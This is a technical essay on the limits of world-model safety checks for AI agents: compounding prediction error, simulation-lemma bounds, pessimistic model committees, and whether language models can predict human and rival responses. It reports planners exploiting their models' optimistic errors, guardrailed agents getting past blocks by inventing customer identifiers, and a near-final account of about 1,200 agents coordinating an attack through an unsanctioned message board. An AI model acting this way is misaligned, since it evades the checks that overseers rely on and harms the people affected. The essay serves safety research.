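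In another experiment, which is especially relevant to safety checks, they split the history of a simulated company into three branches with different later decisions and asked whether each prediction was closer to the outcome of its own branch than to the others. After they corrected for how far apart the outcomes already were, only the structured model was reliably sensitive to the decisions. The recursive and direct models that worked from the raw history were not, even though they were fairly accurate. As Zou's distinction implies, a model can forecast well and still be of little use for comparing plans. Wang, Gao and colleagues tested only simulated text environments, for at most 20 steps, and leave open whether their method improves planning.

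### When premise 3 holds

Premise 3 does not hold in general for single rollouts. Error stays bounded when the system damps differences and the rollout remains among states that the model's training data covered. It grows slowly when most facts stay the same from one step to the next, as they do on a computer. It becomes unmanageable when the system amplifies differences or the plan leads to states that the training data did not cover.

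One plan can involve all of these. On the server with the full disk, a routine that trims temporary files whenever space runs low will keep disk use near the same level, so a mistake about today's file sizes soon stops mattering. The absence of the logs is a persistent fact, since nothing in the next six weeks is likely to bring them back. Once the rollout has recorded their deletion correctly, a model that copies unchanged facts forward could keep that record correct through thousands of steps. If the rollout omits the deletion at the start, the model will copy that mistake forward too.

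The WebShop result suggests an easy improvement for such cases. A search changes nothing in the shop, so a check can run the real search and simulate only the purchase. In the server example, a check can look up whether a backup exists before it simulates the deletion. Real observations like these reset the error to nearly zero, but a check can collect them only about the present, so it cannot observe the auditor's request, which is six weeks away.

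## From wrong predicted states to wrong safety verdicts

Prediction errors matter to a consequence check only if they change its verdict. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of an environment where a television plays static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the wrong picture at every step but still gives every plan exactly the right value, because nothing that matters depends on the static.

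A tiny error can also reverse a verdict. Suppose a vehicle drives towards the edge of a loading dock, and the world model predicts its front wheels will stop one centimetre short. They roll two centimetres further than predicted, and the vehicle falls.

The error bound for a single path helps a little here. If the predicted path stays further from every harmful state than the largest possible error, the verdict must be right. For the vehicle with L = 1 and an error of one centimetre per step, the predicted path must stay more than half a metre from the edge over 50 steps. With L = 1.1 it must stay more than 11.6 metres away, so the check would block almost any plan to use the dock. The log files on the server have no distance from harm, so in cases like this we need to know how far the model's errors can shift the estimated probability of harm.

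### The simulation lemma

Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved the standard result, the simulation lemma, in 2002. It bounds the difference between a policy's expected total reward in the model and in the real system. *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E⁴)* (2021) extends the lemma to bound the difference in expected damage as well.

The lemma compares two systems that have the same states and actions but different probabilities for the next state. For each state and action, we sum the absolute differences between the real and modelled probabilities. The largest sum is ε_T. Half of it is the divergence rate, δ, the largest share of probability that the model can misplace in one step. We halve the sum because it counts misplaced probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it is extra. For example, if a logging service hangs on restart 1 percent of the time and the model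 predicts that it never hangs, the sum is 0.02 and δ is 0.01.

Suppose each step of a plan incurs a penalty between 0 and 1, and the model assigns every state its correct penalty. Over H steps, the standard form of the lemma limits the error in the expected total penalty to δH(H − 1)/2. With δ = 0.01, that limit is 49.5 after 100 steps and 4,995 after 1,000. The second bound is uninformative because the total penalty over 1,000 steps can't exceed 1,000.

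Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the problem to the usual proof. It allows the model to misplace another fraction δ of the total probability at every step, so after enough steps the misplaced probability adds up to more than 1.

In their own proof, they track how much probability the real and modelled distributions still share. We can illustrate this with 1,000 pairs of runs of the same plan, each with a real run and a simulated one that start in the same state. The two sets of probabilities agree on at least 1 − δ of what happens next, so we can match the random draws so that, on average, at most a share δ of the pairs separate. With δ = 0.01, at least 990 pairs are still together after one step. The next step separates at most 1 percent of those 990, which leaves about 980. After t steps, the two distributions still share at least (1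 − δ)^t of their probability. The proof counts a pair as lost once it has separated, even if the two runs later reach the same state.

The limit on the error in total cost then becomes H − (1 − (1 − δ)^H)/δ. With δ = 0.01, the limit is about 37 after 100 steps and 900 after 1,000.

### The chance that harm has occurred

Many safety checks are concerned with a harm that happens once and can't be undone. To apply the overlap argument, we can add a state called "harm has occurred", which the system enters when the harm happens and never leaves. The chance of harm by step t is then simply the chance of being in that state at step t. Two distributions that share at least (1 − δ)^t of their probability can't disagree about one state by more than the remainder. The estimated chance of harm can therefore be wrong by up to:

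1 − (1 − δ)^t

In percentage points, this allows the following errors:

| Divergence rate | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.01 | 10 | 63 | 99 | over 99.9 |
| δ = 0.001 | 1 | 10 | 39 | 63 |
| δ = 0.0001 | 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| δ = 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |

To keep the error within one percentage point over 1,000 steps, δ must be about 0.00001, which means the model can misplace no more than one part in 100,000 at any step.

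When the error is small, it is roughly δ times t, so a horizon ten times as long needs a model ten times as accurate. The horizon grows much faster with accuracy here than it did for the vehicle with L = 1.1, where a tenfold improvement added only about 24 steps. The expansion factor doesn't appear here because the overlap argument already counts a run as entirely wrong once it separates.

The earlier check estimated a plan's risk at 1.2 percent. If the plan has 100 steps and δ is 0.01, the true chance of harm could be as high as about 65 percent, before allowing for sampling error. To guarantee that the risk is below 5 percent, an operator can allow a model error of only 3.8 percentage points, which limits the plan to three steps when δ is 0.01.

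Lobel and Parr use a pair of two-state systems to prove that their limit is the tightest possible, so errors can be as large as it allows. One system never leaves its starting state, while the other moves to a second state with probability δ at each step and stays there. Suppose the second state is "harm has occurred", the unchanging system is the model and the other is reality. The model then predicts no harm at any horizon, while the real chance of harm, if δ is 1 percent, reaches 63 percent after 100 steps. (The safety guarantee by Dalrymple and colleagues weakens by the same arithmetic.) If we swap the two systems, the check predicts a 63 percent chance of harm from a perfectly safe plan.

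### Why actual errors are usually smaller

In the worst case, which is rare in real models, the model misplaces the full share δ at every step, always in the same direction and in a way that affects harm.

Most of the misplaced probability may concern harmless details, such as the order in which services restart. If only a hundredth of it affects the risk of harm, the possible error after 100 steps falls from 63 points to about one. Errors in opposite directions also partly cancel, and in a system that damps differences, runs that have diverged tend to converge again. The limit is especially loose for positions and other continuous quantities, because δ, like total variation, doesn't measure how far apart two states are. For the vehicle that jumps at random, a one-centimetre mistake raises the limit to 100 points after a single step.

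Also, δ is the largest error over all states and actions, most of which a given plan never encounters. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) derives an exact expression for the gap between a policy's simulated and real safety cost. One part is the model's error in predicting the cost of the current step. The other is its error in predicting the next state, counted only as far as it changes later costs. Both parts are averages over the states that the real system visits. Large errors in states that the plan never reaches therefore need not distort the verdict.

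Their experiments also suggest that imperfect estimates of harm are useful. They trained teams of agents inside a world model that predicted each agent's safety cost. In one StarCraft battle task, the cost was the loss of units. Agents that gave predicted cost as much weight as reward lost less than half as many units as agents that ignored cost, and they won more often.

The error is harder to estimate in advance for a plan that nobody has run. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* says that the largest error over all states and actions, which the simulation lemma requires, is difficult to assess in practice. It gives another version of the lemma that uses the model's average error on recorded data and adds a term for how far the policy under test departs from the policy that produced the records. Both the model-error term and the departure term grow with the square of the horizon.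 The measure of departure becomes infinite if the policy takes an action that never occurs in the records. If every recorded administrator copied logs before deleting them, the bound on the error is infinite for an agent that deletes logs without copying them, so it gives no assurance that the simulation is accurate.

Shmueli and Shperberg likewise conclude that a safety margin based on model error would need useful error bounds, which training data can't provide. They adjust the weight on safety based on the harm they measure in real episodes. This is reasonable in a game, where lost units return for the next battle, but a consequence check is supposed to prevent the first real loss.

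### How search finds the check's mistakes

So far, we have assumed that the plan is independent of the check's errors. In practice, an agent generates many plans and chooses among them, and its choice can favour plans that the check gets wrong.

Suppose an agent with a full disk considers 1,000 ways of freeing space, of which 100 are harmful. The check misses 5 percent of the harmful plans and raises false alarms on 10 percent of the harmless ones. On average, 5 harmful and 810 harmless plans pass. If the agent picked one of these at random, it would pick a harmful plan 0.6 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent without the check.

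But the agent picks the plan with the highest score, perhaps the one that frees the most space with the least work. Deleting the logs scores better than copying them to another machine first. If harmful shortcuts like this always score best, the agent will choose a harmful plan whenever the check misses at least one. If there are 100 harmful candidates and the check still misses each one independently with a probability of 5 percent, the chance that the agent chooses a harmful plan is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4 percent.

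If the score were unrelated to harm, the figure would stay at 0.6 percent, and if harmful plans scored worst, it would be lower. To work out how much protection a check gives, we therefore need to know how the agent scores plans and how many it tries, as well as the check's rates of misses and false alarms. The chance that at least one harmful plan gets through falls to about 40 percent with 10 harmful candidates instead of 100, so the same check can give less protection when the agent searches more thoroughly.

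The problem gets worse if the agent plans with the same world model that the check uses. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls a planner "an adversarial consumer of its own model", because its search for high predicted returns leads it to the model's optimistic errors. This can happen without any intention to deceive. Dann and colleagues observe that a model can be 99 percent accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition that a policy can learn to visit repeatedly.

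A separate model for the check would help, since a plan would then have to exploit errors in both models. Wang and colleagues say the value of a simulated evaluation depends on whether the evaluator is sufficiently independent of the system it evaluates. A second neural network is not enough to ensure independence, because two models trained on the same server records may both have learned that cleared logs go with healthy machines.

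Dann and colleagues propose training the simulator in a game against the planner. One player searches for policies whose simulated value differs most from their real value, and the other corrects the simulator. In a controlled two-dimensional test, this reduced prediction error in the strategically important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. The method selects which real transitions to collect next, so using it for a safety check could require trying, in the real world, the plans whose consequences are in doubt.

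*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a more general reason for concern. It defines a model as exploitable if the model ranks a policy above one that performs better in the real system. The paper assumes that an agent can vary its action probabilities freely, and that some policies are better than others both in the model and in reality. It proves that under these conditions the model is exploitable unless its ranking of all policies exactly matches their real ranking.

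The proof can be pictured with two landscapes, one for the model and one for the real system. Each point is a policy, and its height is the policy's value. Unless the uphill directions agree everywhere, there is a point where a small step leads up in one landscape and down in the other. The model ranks the policies at the two ends of that step in the wrong order. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies doesn't remove the problem.

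Many of these reversals may be too small to matter. The paper therefore examines when a model can reverse the ranking of two policies that differ by more than a margin, m, both in the model and in reality. It assumes rewards between 0 and 1 per step and gives later rewards less weight, which creates an effective horizon. If each step counts 10 percent less than the one before, for example, the effective horizon is 10 steps. No reversal exceeds the margin if the effective horizon is shorter than √(m/δ). With a margin of 1, the maximum reward for one step, this permits a horizon of about 10 steps when δ = 0.01 and about 100 when δ = 0.0001. The exact formula, which the paper derives from Lobel and Parr's result, permits 11 steps when δ = 0.01. Here a tenfold longer horizon requires a model a hundred times as accurate, because rewards accumulate at every step, whereas a one-off harm counts only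 once.

The theorem doesn't establish how often a planner will find a serious reversal, and some experiments are reassuring. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tests a planner that adjusts its actions in whatever direction raises the predicted return. On a task that involves swinging a two-link pendulum upright, the predicted and actual returns differed little. The paper suggests that this was because the planner looked only a short way ahead and planned again after each step. A check that approves a whole plan in advance has to look further ahead and can't replan along the way.

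In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), all the planners compared overestimated their returns by similar amounts, 2.05 to 2.19 when they planned 10 steps ahead and 2.41 to 2.56 at 30 steps. According to the paper, this kind of overestimate was expected from the way the value estimates were trained. The paper found no evidence that its main method, which combines gradient-based optimisation with random sampling, exploited the model more than sampling alone did. This makes it less likely that a stronger optimiser always exploits a model more. But every planner searches for good plans, so the figures don't show how much of the overestimate comes from search itself.

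### Assuming the worst plausible model

A check could guard against optimistic errors by comparing several models and using the most pessimistic one that is still plausible. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a committee whose members hold different theories about the world, all compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee adopts the highest chance of harm that any member predicts, it can't underestimate the true chance, as it could if it averaged the predictions and the other members outweighed the one who is right.

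Since theories are rarely equally plausible, the method gives each one a probability and updates it as data arrive. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The check blocks an action if any kept theory predicts a chance of harm above the threshold.

The guarantee holds because the true theory generated the data, so the data seldom count heavily against it. Let f be the chance of failure that the operator will accept. The probability that the true theory's weight ever falls below f times its starting weight is at most f. If α is smaller than f times that starting weight, then with probability at least 1 − f the check always keeps the true theory. The highest estimate is then never lower than the true chance of harm.

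For example, if the true theory starts with a weight of one in a thousand and the operator accepts a 5 percent chance of failure, α must be below one in 20,000. The check then has to include theories that the data have made very improbable.

This proof holds even when observations depend on one another, as they do when an agent's actions change what it observes later. It assumes that the true theory is on the list from the start. The check must also calculate the probabilities and search for the most pessimistic theory, and Bengio and colleagues list both as open problems for realistic systems.

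The method was tested on a game with ten possible actions and 1,024 possible rules for the rewards. The agent sought high rewards, but a reward above a certain level caused an explosion and ended the game. With α close to 0, the check kept many theories and rejected almost all actions, so the agent seldom died and earned little. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and the agent often died. Intermediate values performed much like a check that averaged over the theories. Even a check that used the true rules allowed many deaths at a threshold of 10 percent per action. If every action had exactly that risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 actions would be 93 percent.

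In this game the harm was only one step away. Pessimism should have much greater drawbacks at long horizons, because small differences between plausible models can compound. Two models that differ by δ = 0.01 per step can differ by 63 percentage points in their estimated chance of harm after 100 steps. If one predicts no harm and the other predicts a 63 percent chance, a pessimistic check has to use the 63 percent.

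Using more models also produces more false alarms. In the example of the 1,000 plans, a single model wrongly blocked 10 percent of the 900 harmless ones, so 810 passed. If 20 plausible models each wrongly blocked 10 percent independently, and any one of them could block a plan, only about 109 harmless plans would pass.

More data would reduce the disagreement, but slowly. If a model predicts a one in 100,000 chance of harm per step when the true chance is zero, each harmless step multiplies its weight relative to the true model by 0.99999. Reducing that weight to a twentieth of its initial value therefore takes about 300,000 harmless steps. The harm must also have been possible in each of those steps. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to limit this overcaution and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

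A pessimistic check can block nearly everything and still miss a harm that none of its models includes. If none of them represents auditors, they will all rate clearing the logs as safe. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, found a similar failure in a simulated car. They trained its world model without a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. A measure of disagreement among several predictions stayed low even where the predictions were wrong, and the safety filters they used for comparison let the car collide with an obstacle.

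Their own filter compares each prediction with what the car observes next. It uses the size of recent errors to set a range of plausible states around the next prediction, and judges safety by the worst state in that range. When the car entered the slippery area, the errors grew, the range widened and the filter steered the car away in time. The filter can be cautious where the model is failing and permissive elsewhere, unlike a check with a fixed list of pessimistic models.

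This works because the car detects the model's errors before it reaches the obstacle. On the server, the model may predict everything correctly for six weeks, and its first visible error will be failing to predict the auditor's request.

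## Branching futures and the responses of other agents

The auditor's request is one of many events that could involve the server in the next six weeks. A disk could fail, the agent could tidy up again, or a customer could demand a refund that depends on the old records. Under Premise 3, this branching and the horizon are both sources of rollout error.

A check can take the probabilities of chance events, such as disk failures, from past records. It can simulate the agent's later choices by running the agent on the predicted states, although Lambert and colleagues found that this raised prediction error about tenfold on their robots. People's responses are harder to predict, because the check can't run a person as it runs the agent, and people may have reasons to act differently than they did in the past.

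### How fast the paths multiply

Suppose an agent sets prices for an online shop and proposes to cut the price of a kettle. Each week a rival shop can respond in ten ways, such as ignoring the cut, matching it, undercutting it or offering free delivery. After one week there are 10 possible futures, after two weeks 100, and after six weeks a million. If the agent also chooses among three moves each week, and demand is either strong or weak, each week multiplies the number of futures by 60, giving about 47 billion after six weeks.

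With b possibilities per exchange, H exchanges give b^H paths. If the only possibilities are the rival's ten responses each week, a computer ten times as fast extends the check by one week.

If the future depends only on the two shops' prices and the stock in the warehouse, the check can merge all paths that lead to the same prices and stock. With 500 such combinations, it has to consider at most 500 × 60 × 6 = 180,000 steps, however many paths there are. But a rival that the shop has undercut three times may respond to the fourth cut differently from the first, so the check has to include that history in the state, which multiplies the number of states.

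### What sampling can estimate

A check that only needs the average risk doesn't have to visit every path, because it can use the share of random rollouts that end in harm. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far that share is likely to be from the model's true average. With n independent rollouts, the probability of an error larger than t is at most:

2·exp(−2nt²)

For an error of at most one percentage point with 95 percent confidence, t is 0.01 and the expression must equal 0.05. That gives n = ln(40)/0.0002, or about 18,400 rollouts. Neither H nor the number of branches appears in the formula, so 18,400 rollouts are enough whether there are two possible paths or 47 billion. For the same reason, pollsters can use samples of similar size for small and large countries.

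The computation required grows only in proportion to the length of the rollouts. For six weeks of pricing, 18,400 rollouts require about 110,000 simulated weeks. Greater precision adds more computation, since limiting the error to a tenth of a percentage point takes a hundred times as many rollouts, about 1.84 million.

All of this concerns the average risk in the model, which can still differ from the real risk by as much as the divergence-rate bound allows.

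Sampling is also unreliable for rare disasters. Suppose that one price cut in 10,000 sets off a chain of responses that bankrupts the shop. The chance of missing this in n rollouts is 0.9999^n, which falls to 5 percent only after about 30,000 rollouts. With 18,400 rollouts, there is a 16 percent chance that the disaster never appears and the check estimates the risk as zero. That estimate is well within one percentage point of the true risk, yet an agent that makes 10,000 such price cuts has a 63 percent chance of bankrupting the shop. Engineers can use fewer rollouts if they steer them towards rare events and correct the estimate afterwards, but they need to know roughly which chains of responses are dangerous.

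### When somebody chooses the worst branch

Averaging over the branches makes sense if their probabilities are stable. Suppose exactly one of the rival's million possible response sequences ruins the shop. If the rival picked responses at random, the risk would be one in a million, and 18,400 rollouts would have less than a 2 percent chance of including the harmful sequence. But a rival that wants to ruin the shop and knows the sequence will choose it, so the risk is 100 percent.

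If the other agent responds strategically, the check therefore has to search for the responses that are worst for the plan. It may have to go through all million sequences, unless some lead to the same state or it can rule out whole groups at once.

Assuming the worst of everyone is rarely sensible, though. A customer could in principle sue over any email, so a check that always assumed the most harmful response would block nearly every email. A rival shop usually wants profit and cares little whether its competitor survives. A more realistic check would assume that each responder pursues its own goals, but this requires knowing those goals and how carefully the responder thinks. It is reasonable to assume the worst case for a fraudster looking for weaknesses and an average response for most customers.

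### How far exhaustive checking reaches

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe plans for agents built on language models. It reports that existing systems can verify plans of 5 to 30 actions. The number of states grows too fast with plan length for them to handle longer plans, and none of the studies applied exhaustive checking to realistic software tasks, which may involve hundreds of actions.

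Fixed workflows are much easier to check. If developers lay out in advance which step can follow which, the workflow is a finite graph, and paths merge wherever they reach the same node. The tool AgentProof checks workflow graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. Among 18 workflows, it found structural defects in 27 percent, and 55 percent failed a rule about human approval. These figures come from a single study, and Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence as very low certainty. The method also doesn't apply to agents that decide each step after seeing the result of the last one, as most deployed agents do.

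Exhaustive checking covers every path in a formal description, but if the description is wrong, the check can still pass a dangerous plan as safe. On one benchmark, GPT-4o translated planning problems from ordinary language into a formal planning language. Its translations were grammatical 96.1 percent of the time but expressed the intended problem only 24.8 percent of the time. The best specially trained model expressed the intended problem 34.2 percent of the time. Newer models may do better.

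Adding other agents turns the computation into a harder class of problem. For a single agent, the time needed to check a standard type of property grows only as a power of the model's size. When several agents run side by side, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete in the size of their separate models, and nobody knows an efficient general method for solving PSPACE-complete problems.

Checking what a group of agents could bring about together is manageable if every agent can see everything. If agents can't see one another's internal states but remember all that they have observed, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer it in every case. Dantas and colleagues consider this the realistic case for language-model agents. A limit of H steps makes the problem decidable because only finitely many paths remain, but the number of paths again makes the check difficult. The two studies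 of multi-agent verification in the survey avoided the difficulty by describing the group as one machine.

### Why responses are harder to predict than physics

People change their behaviour when they learn about a plan or expect one, whereas a bridge doesn't become weaker because an engineer has calculated its strength. When a company cuts its prices, for example, a rival sees the cut and responds. If the rival hears about it a week early, it may respond before the cut happens.

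People can also change their behaviour in response to the check's verdicts, and the check then has to predict that new behaviour. Suppose rivals learn that the shop's check blocks any price cut likely to start a price war. Each rival then has a reason to threaten a price war, even if none would go through with it.

The closest experimental evidence is about people who know they are dealing with an AI. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) cites an experiment by Barak and Costa-Gomes in which players tried to guess a fraction of the average guess. People chose significantly lower numbers against language models than against other people, closer to the game-theoretic equilibrium. A model trained on games between people would have predicted numbers that were too high.

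AI agents also change course when a check stops them. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of two language models that used software tools to carry out customer transactions. A guardrail blocked up to 94 percent of their unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both correctly and safely. When the guardrail blocked one approach, they tried others, such as inventing customer identifiers. Nobody has independently replicated these figures, but a consequence check that stops simulating at the blocked action would still miss whatever the agent tries next.

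Other agents keep adapting over repeated encounters, so a prediction that was right last month can be wrong today. Past data also come from different circumstances. The kettle shop's records may show that rivals seldom respond to price cuts, but a human manager may have made those cuts a few times a year. An agent that changes prices every hour may provoke a different response. The economist Robert Lucas made this criticism of economic forecasting in 1976, arguing that relationships estimated under one policy can break down under another because people adjust to the new policy.

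Even a moving object that doesn't adapt can take more data to learn than a fixed hazard. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) studied shields, programs that block an action if it leaves too small a chance of staying safe. They gave their shield the possible events, and it learned how probable each was from the agent's experience in five small simulated environments. Four had static hazards, and in the fifth an aircraft had to keep its distance from another plane that changed altitude at random.

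With most of the estimation methods tested, the shield for the static hazards could usually find an action that met its safety threshold after one or two updates, each based on another 1,000 practice runs. Its estimates improved most slowly in the aircraft environment, where it mostly had to use actions close to the safest one available. Brorholt and colleagues attribute this to the extra data needed to learn the other plane's behaviour. Under default settings, the final policy had an 8.3 percent chance of an unsafe run there and at most 4.5 percent in the other environments.

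The environments also differ in other ways, so the other plane may not explain the whole gap. But its behaviour was easy to learn, because its odds never changed and more data could only improve the estimates. A strategic opponent can change its behaviour after the shield has learned it, and the shield would then assign high confidence to outdated estimates because of the old data.

### How well language models predict people

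A check could simulate human responses with a language model, which has learned how people behave from a huge amount of text. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), a review, describes research in which GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative strength of effects in a wide range of social science experiments, including unpublished ones. In many cases, the model was more reliable than human experts. Other research in the review found blind spots around sensitive subjects such as gender, ethnicity and social norms.

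Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, tested predictions about strategic decisions in games that nobody had played. They started from a game in which each player asks for an amount of money between 11 and 20, and earns a bonus for asking for exactly one less than the other player. Success depends on how many steps ahead the other player thinks. They instructed copies of GPT-4o to reason to different depths, and chose the mixture of copies that best matched the choices of fewer than 200 people.

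They then defined a family of 883,320 new games, drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play them. In the average game, the tuned mixture gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o did without special instructions. It gave them 1.38 times as much as a Nash equilibrium, in which every player's choice is the best reply to the others' choices. This is strong evidence because the test games were a random sample and the agents were fixed in advance. However, the study measured only people's first moves, before they could learn from anyone's response, so in the kettle example it applies only to the rival's first week.

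Training on human data improves predictions further. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on responses from about 400,000 participants in 210 experiments. On unseen studies, the best model's predictions were 26 percent closer to the distribution of human responses than those of the same model without this training, and 13 percent closer than GPT-4o's.

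*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) presents Chiron, a model trained and evaluated on data including 78 social science experiments. In its developers' own tests, Chiron predicted individual behaviour up to 28.4 percent better than frontier language models and reduced the error in estimated effects by 82 to 94 percent.

A consequence check must estimate a plan's effect, which is what will change if the plan goes ahead. A model can estimate this badly even if its simulated people give realistic answers. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested this on an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. The experiment measured how 11 interventions changed people's beliefs about climate change, their support for climate policy and their actions. Three small language models simulated each participant's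 answers.

The language models' simulated answers were nearly as close to the real ones as the predictions of two simple regression models fitted to human data. But the language models' estimates of the interventions' effects were off by an average of 8.7 to 9.4 percentage points, compared with 4.3 to 4.4 points for the regressions. Across countries, the realism of the answers was only weakly correlated with the accuracy of the estimated effects (r = 0.10).

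Li and Ji also tried to improve the models by choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic answers for people who had received no intervention. This prompt, which included the answers of similar respondents, made the effect estimates worse in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's estimates of effects on action, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A prompt based on a psychological theory instead reduced the models' overall error to between 5.4 and 5.8 points. So language models can do considerably better, but a developer who judged prompts by realism alone would not have consistently found the better prompt.

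Errors were largest for actions. Among real participants, belief in climate change correlated only weakly (0.11) with climate-friendly action. In the simulated data, the correlation ranged from 0.39 to 0.75, depending on the prompt, so the simulated people acted on their beliefs far more consistently than real people did. A check built on such a model might overestimate how likely customers are to boycott a company they disapprove of, or how likely staff are to follow a rule they agree with.

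Li and Ji used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, which are weak models by current standards. Chiron's results suggest that specialised training can greatly reduce this kind of error, but that training needs experiments with measured effects. For a new kind of plan, there may be no such experiments, and the developer can then judge the simulation only by how realistic it seems.

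### Predicting an opponent who adapts

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* compares fifteen studies from 2022 to 2026 and finds that language models playing games are generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than human players. If a check simulates the rival shop with a model like this, it may underestimate the risk of a price war in every rollout, and sampling more rollouts wouldn't correct this bias.

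*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tests how well language models can work out an adaptive opponent's thinking. The models play 50-round matches of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. The seeker wins a round by choosing the same place as the hider, and otherwise the hider wins. Some opponents are programs that form beliefs about the other player and update them after each round. Because the researchers know how these programs work, they can compare a model's predictions with the opponent's actual beliefs and the probability of each move it could make.

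GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 66.7 percent of 54 decisions when it had only the history of play, and in 96.3 percent when the researchers told it the opponent's true beliefs. It could also calculate the opponent's next move almost exactly in nearly every case if it knew the rules the opponent used to update its beliefs. It had difficulty inferring those beliefs from past moves. In a separate test, its reports of the beliefs were less accurate than a constant guess of 50 percent.

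A consequence check has to infer a rival shop's beliefs, because the shop doesn't publish them. The evidence comes from a small number of decisions against programs, so it gives only a rough idea of how GPT-5.4 would do against people.

Xie and colleagues also tested a smaller model trained by reinforcement learning, scoring it on a scale of −50 to +50 per match. Against an opponent that repeated winning moves and changed losing ones, it scored 38 as seeker and 33 as hider. Against a program that modelled its opponent's learning, it scored about 1 in either role. It lost to GPT-5.4, scoring −8.6 as seeker and −17.5 as hider. The researchers had no matching results from before this training, so they couldn't measure its effect, but the scores show that doing well against one kind of opponent is poor evidence of doing well against another.

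*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) used an inspection game, in which one player decides whether to inspect and the other whether to comply. When a prompt encouraged the models to predict their opponent's move, GPT-4.1 did so better than chance, DeepSeek no better than chance and Gemini worse than chance. A model's general reputation may therefore be a poor guide to how well it simulates other agents.

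Predictions of other agents' actions can also fail when the consequences are most serious. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), frontier models played leaders in simulated nuclear crises and predicted each other's actions every turn. Each action had a score on an escalation ladder, such as 175 for nuclear posturing and 850 for a strategic nuclear threat. On average, Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. The paper describes the predictions as often accurate but sometimes catastrophically wrong when it mattered most.

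GPT-5.2 also systematically underestimated aggression, which is a dangerous error in a safety check because it can cause the check to miss harmful outcomes. An average error of 97 points could come from many small mistakes or a few enormous ones, and the check's verdict may depend on a single turn in which an opponent who has been posturing makes a serious threat.

### Simulating how society responds to advice

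The most ambitious use of simulated responses is to forecast how a whole society would react. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that forecasts how society would react to a language model's advice. If a user asks for help with an economic policy, for example, the system might project changes in employment and public opinion.

Starting from the user's request and a model's draft answer, a language model lists events that the advice could cause, then events that could follow from each of those, level by level. Every event gets a rough rating (low, medium or high) for likelihood and severity, and a time frame of days, months or years. The system stops at a set depth or when only unlikely events remain. It then picks the most likely and severe events, identifies the groups of people they would affect, and describes each group's concerns. The model that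 wrote the draft uses all this to revise its answer.

The team compared the revised answers with those of other methods on three safety benchmarks, using 100 prompts from each and GPT-4o as the judge. When a version of Vicuna wrote the answers, the system won 92, 76 and 54 percent of comparisons with a method in which several copies of a model debate the answer. The lowest figure came from a benchmark with long, deliberately misleading prompts. Many prompts in these benchmarks are openly harmful, such as requests for help with a crime, so answering them better doesn't require much foresight.

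To test foresight more directly, Sun and colleagues created 100 harmless-looking prompts whose answers could lead to indirect harm if somebody acted on them. They report an improvement of more than 20 percent in recognising these cases. But language models wrote the prompts and proposed the long-term consequences. Human annotators then judged whether the chains of events led to a harm that made sense to them, and assigned the final labels. The labels therefore record which harms people find plausible. Nobody acted on the advice and observed what happened, so the result can't show that the system predicts real consequences.

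The one comparison with real events is a case study of the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The researchers described an engineering team that wanted its software to detect emissions tests and adjust the engine during them, without giving names or dates. The model first offered to help. After the simulation predicted an investigation and public outcry, the model's revised answer advised against the idea. This evidence is limited because a model trained on news can recognise such a heavily reported scandal without the company's name, and because it is a single case that the researchers chose themselves.

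The system doesn't assign numerical probabilities to the paths, so it can't estimate an overall risk of harm. The computation it needs grows as b^d, where b is the number of events that follow each event and d is the depth. Ten events per step and a depth of six give a million paths, as in the kettle example, although the system can drop unlikely branches early. Of the errors the researchers found in the simulated sequences, 71.6 percent were errors of causation, which matters because a consequence check depends on getting causation right.

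A system like this can still draw attention to harms that nobody had considered, and a person can then investigate each one. It is useful for this even if only some of the harms it lists are real. But it could clear a plan as safe only if its list included every serious harm.

### When many agents act together

The simulations discussed so far follow one plan and the responses to it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an attack that AI agents at OpenAI coordinated over several days in July 2026 against Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary of the same title that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments) used a shared message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. A check that simulated one agent's plan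 inside its own sandbox would not have represented this harm.

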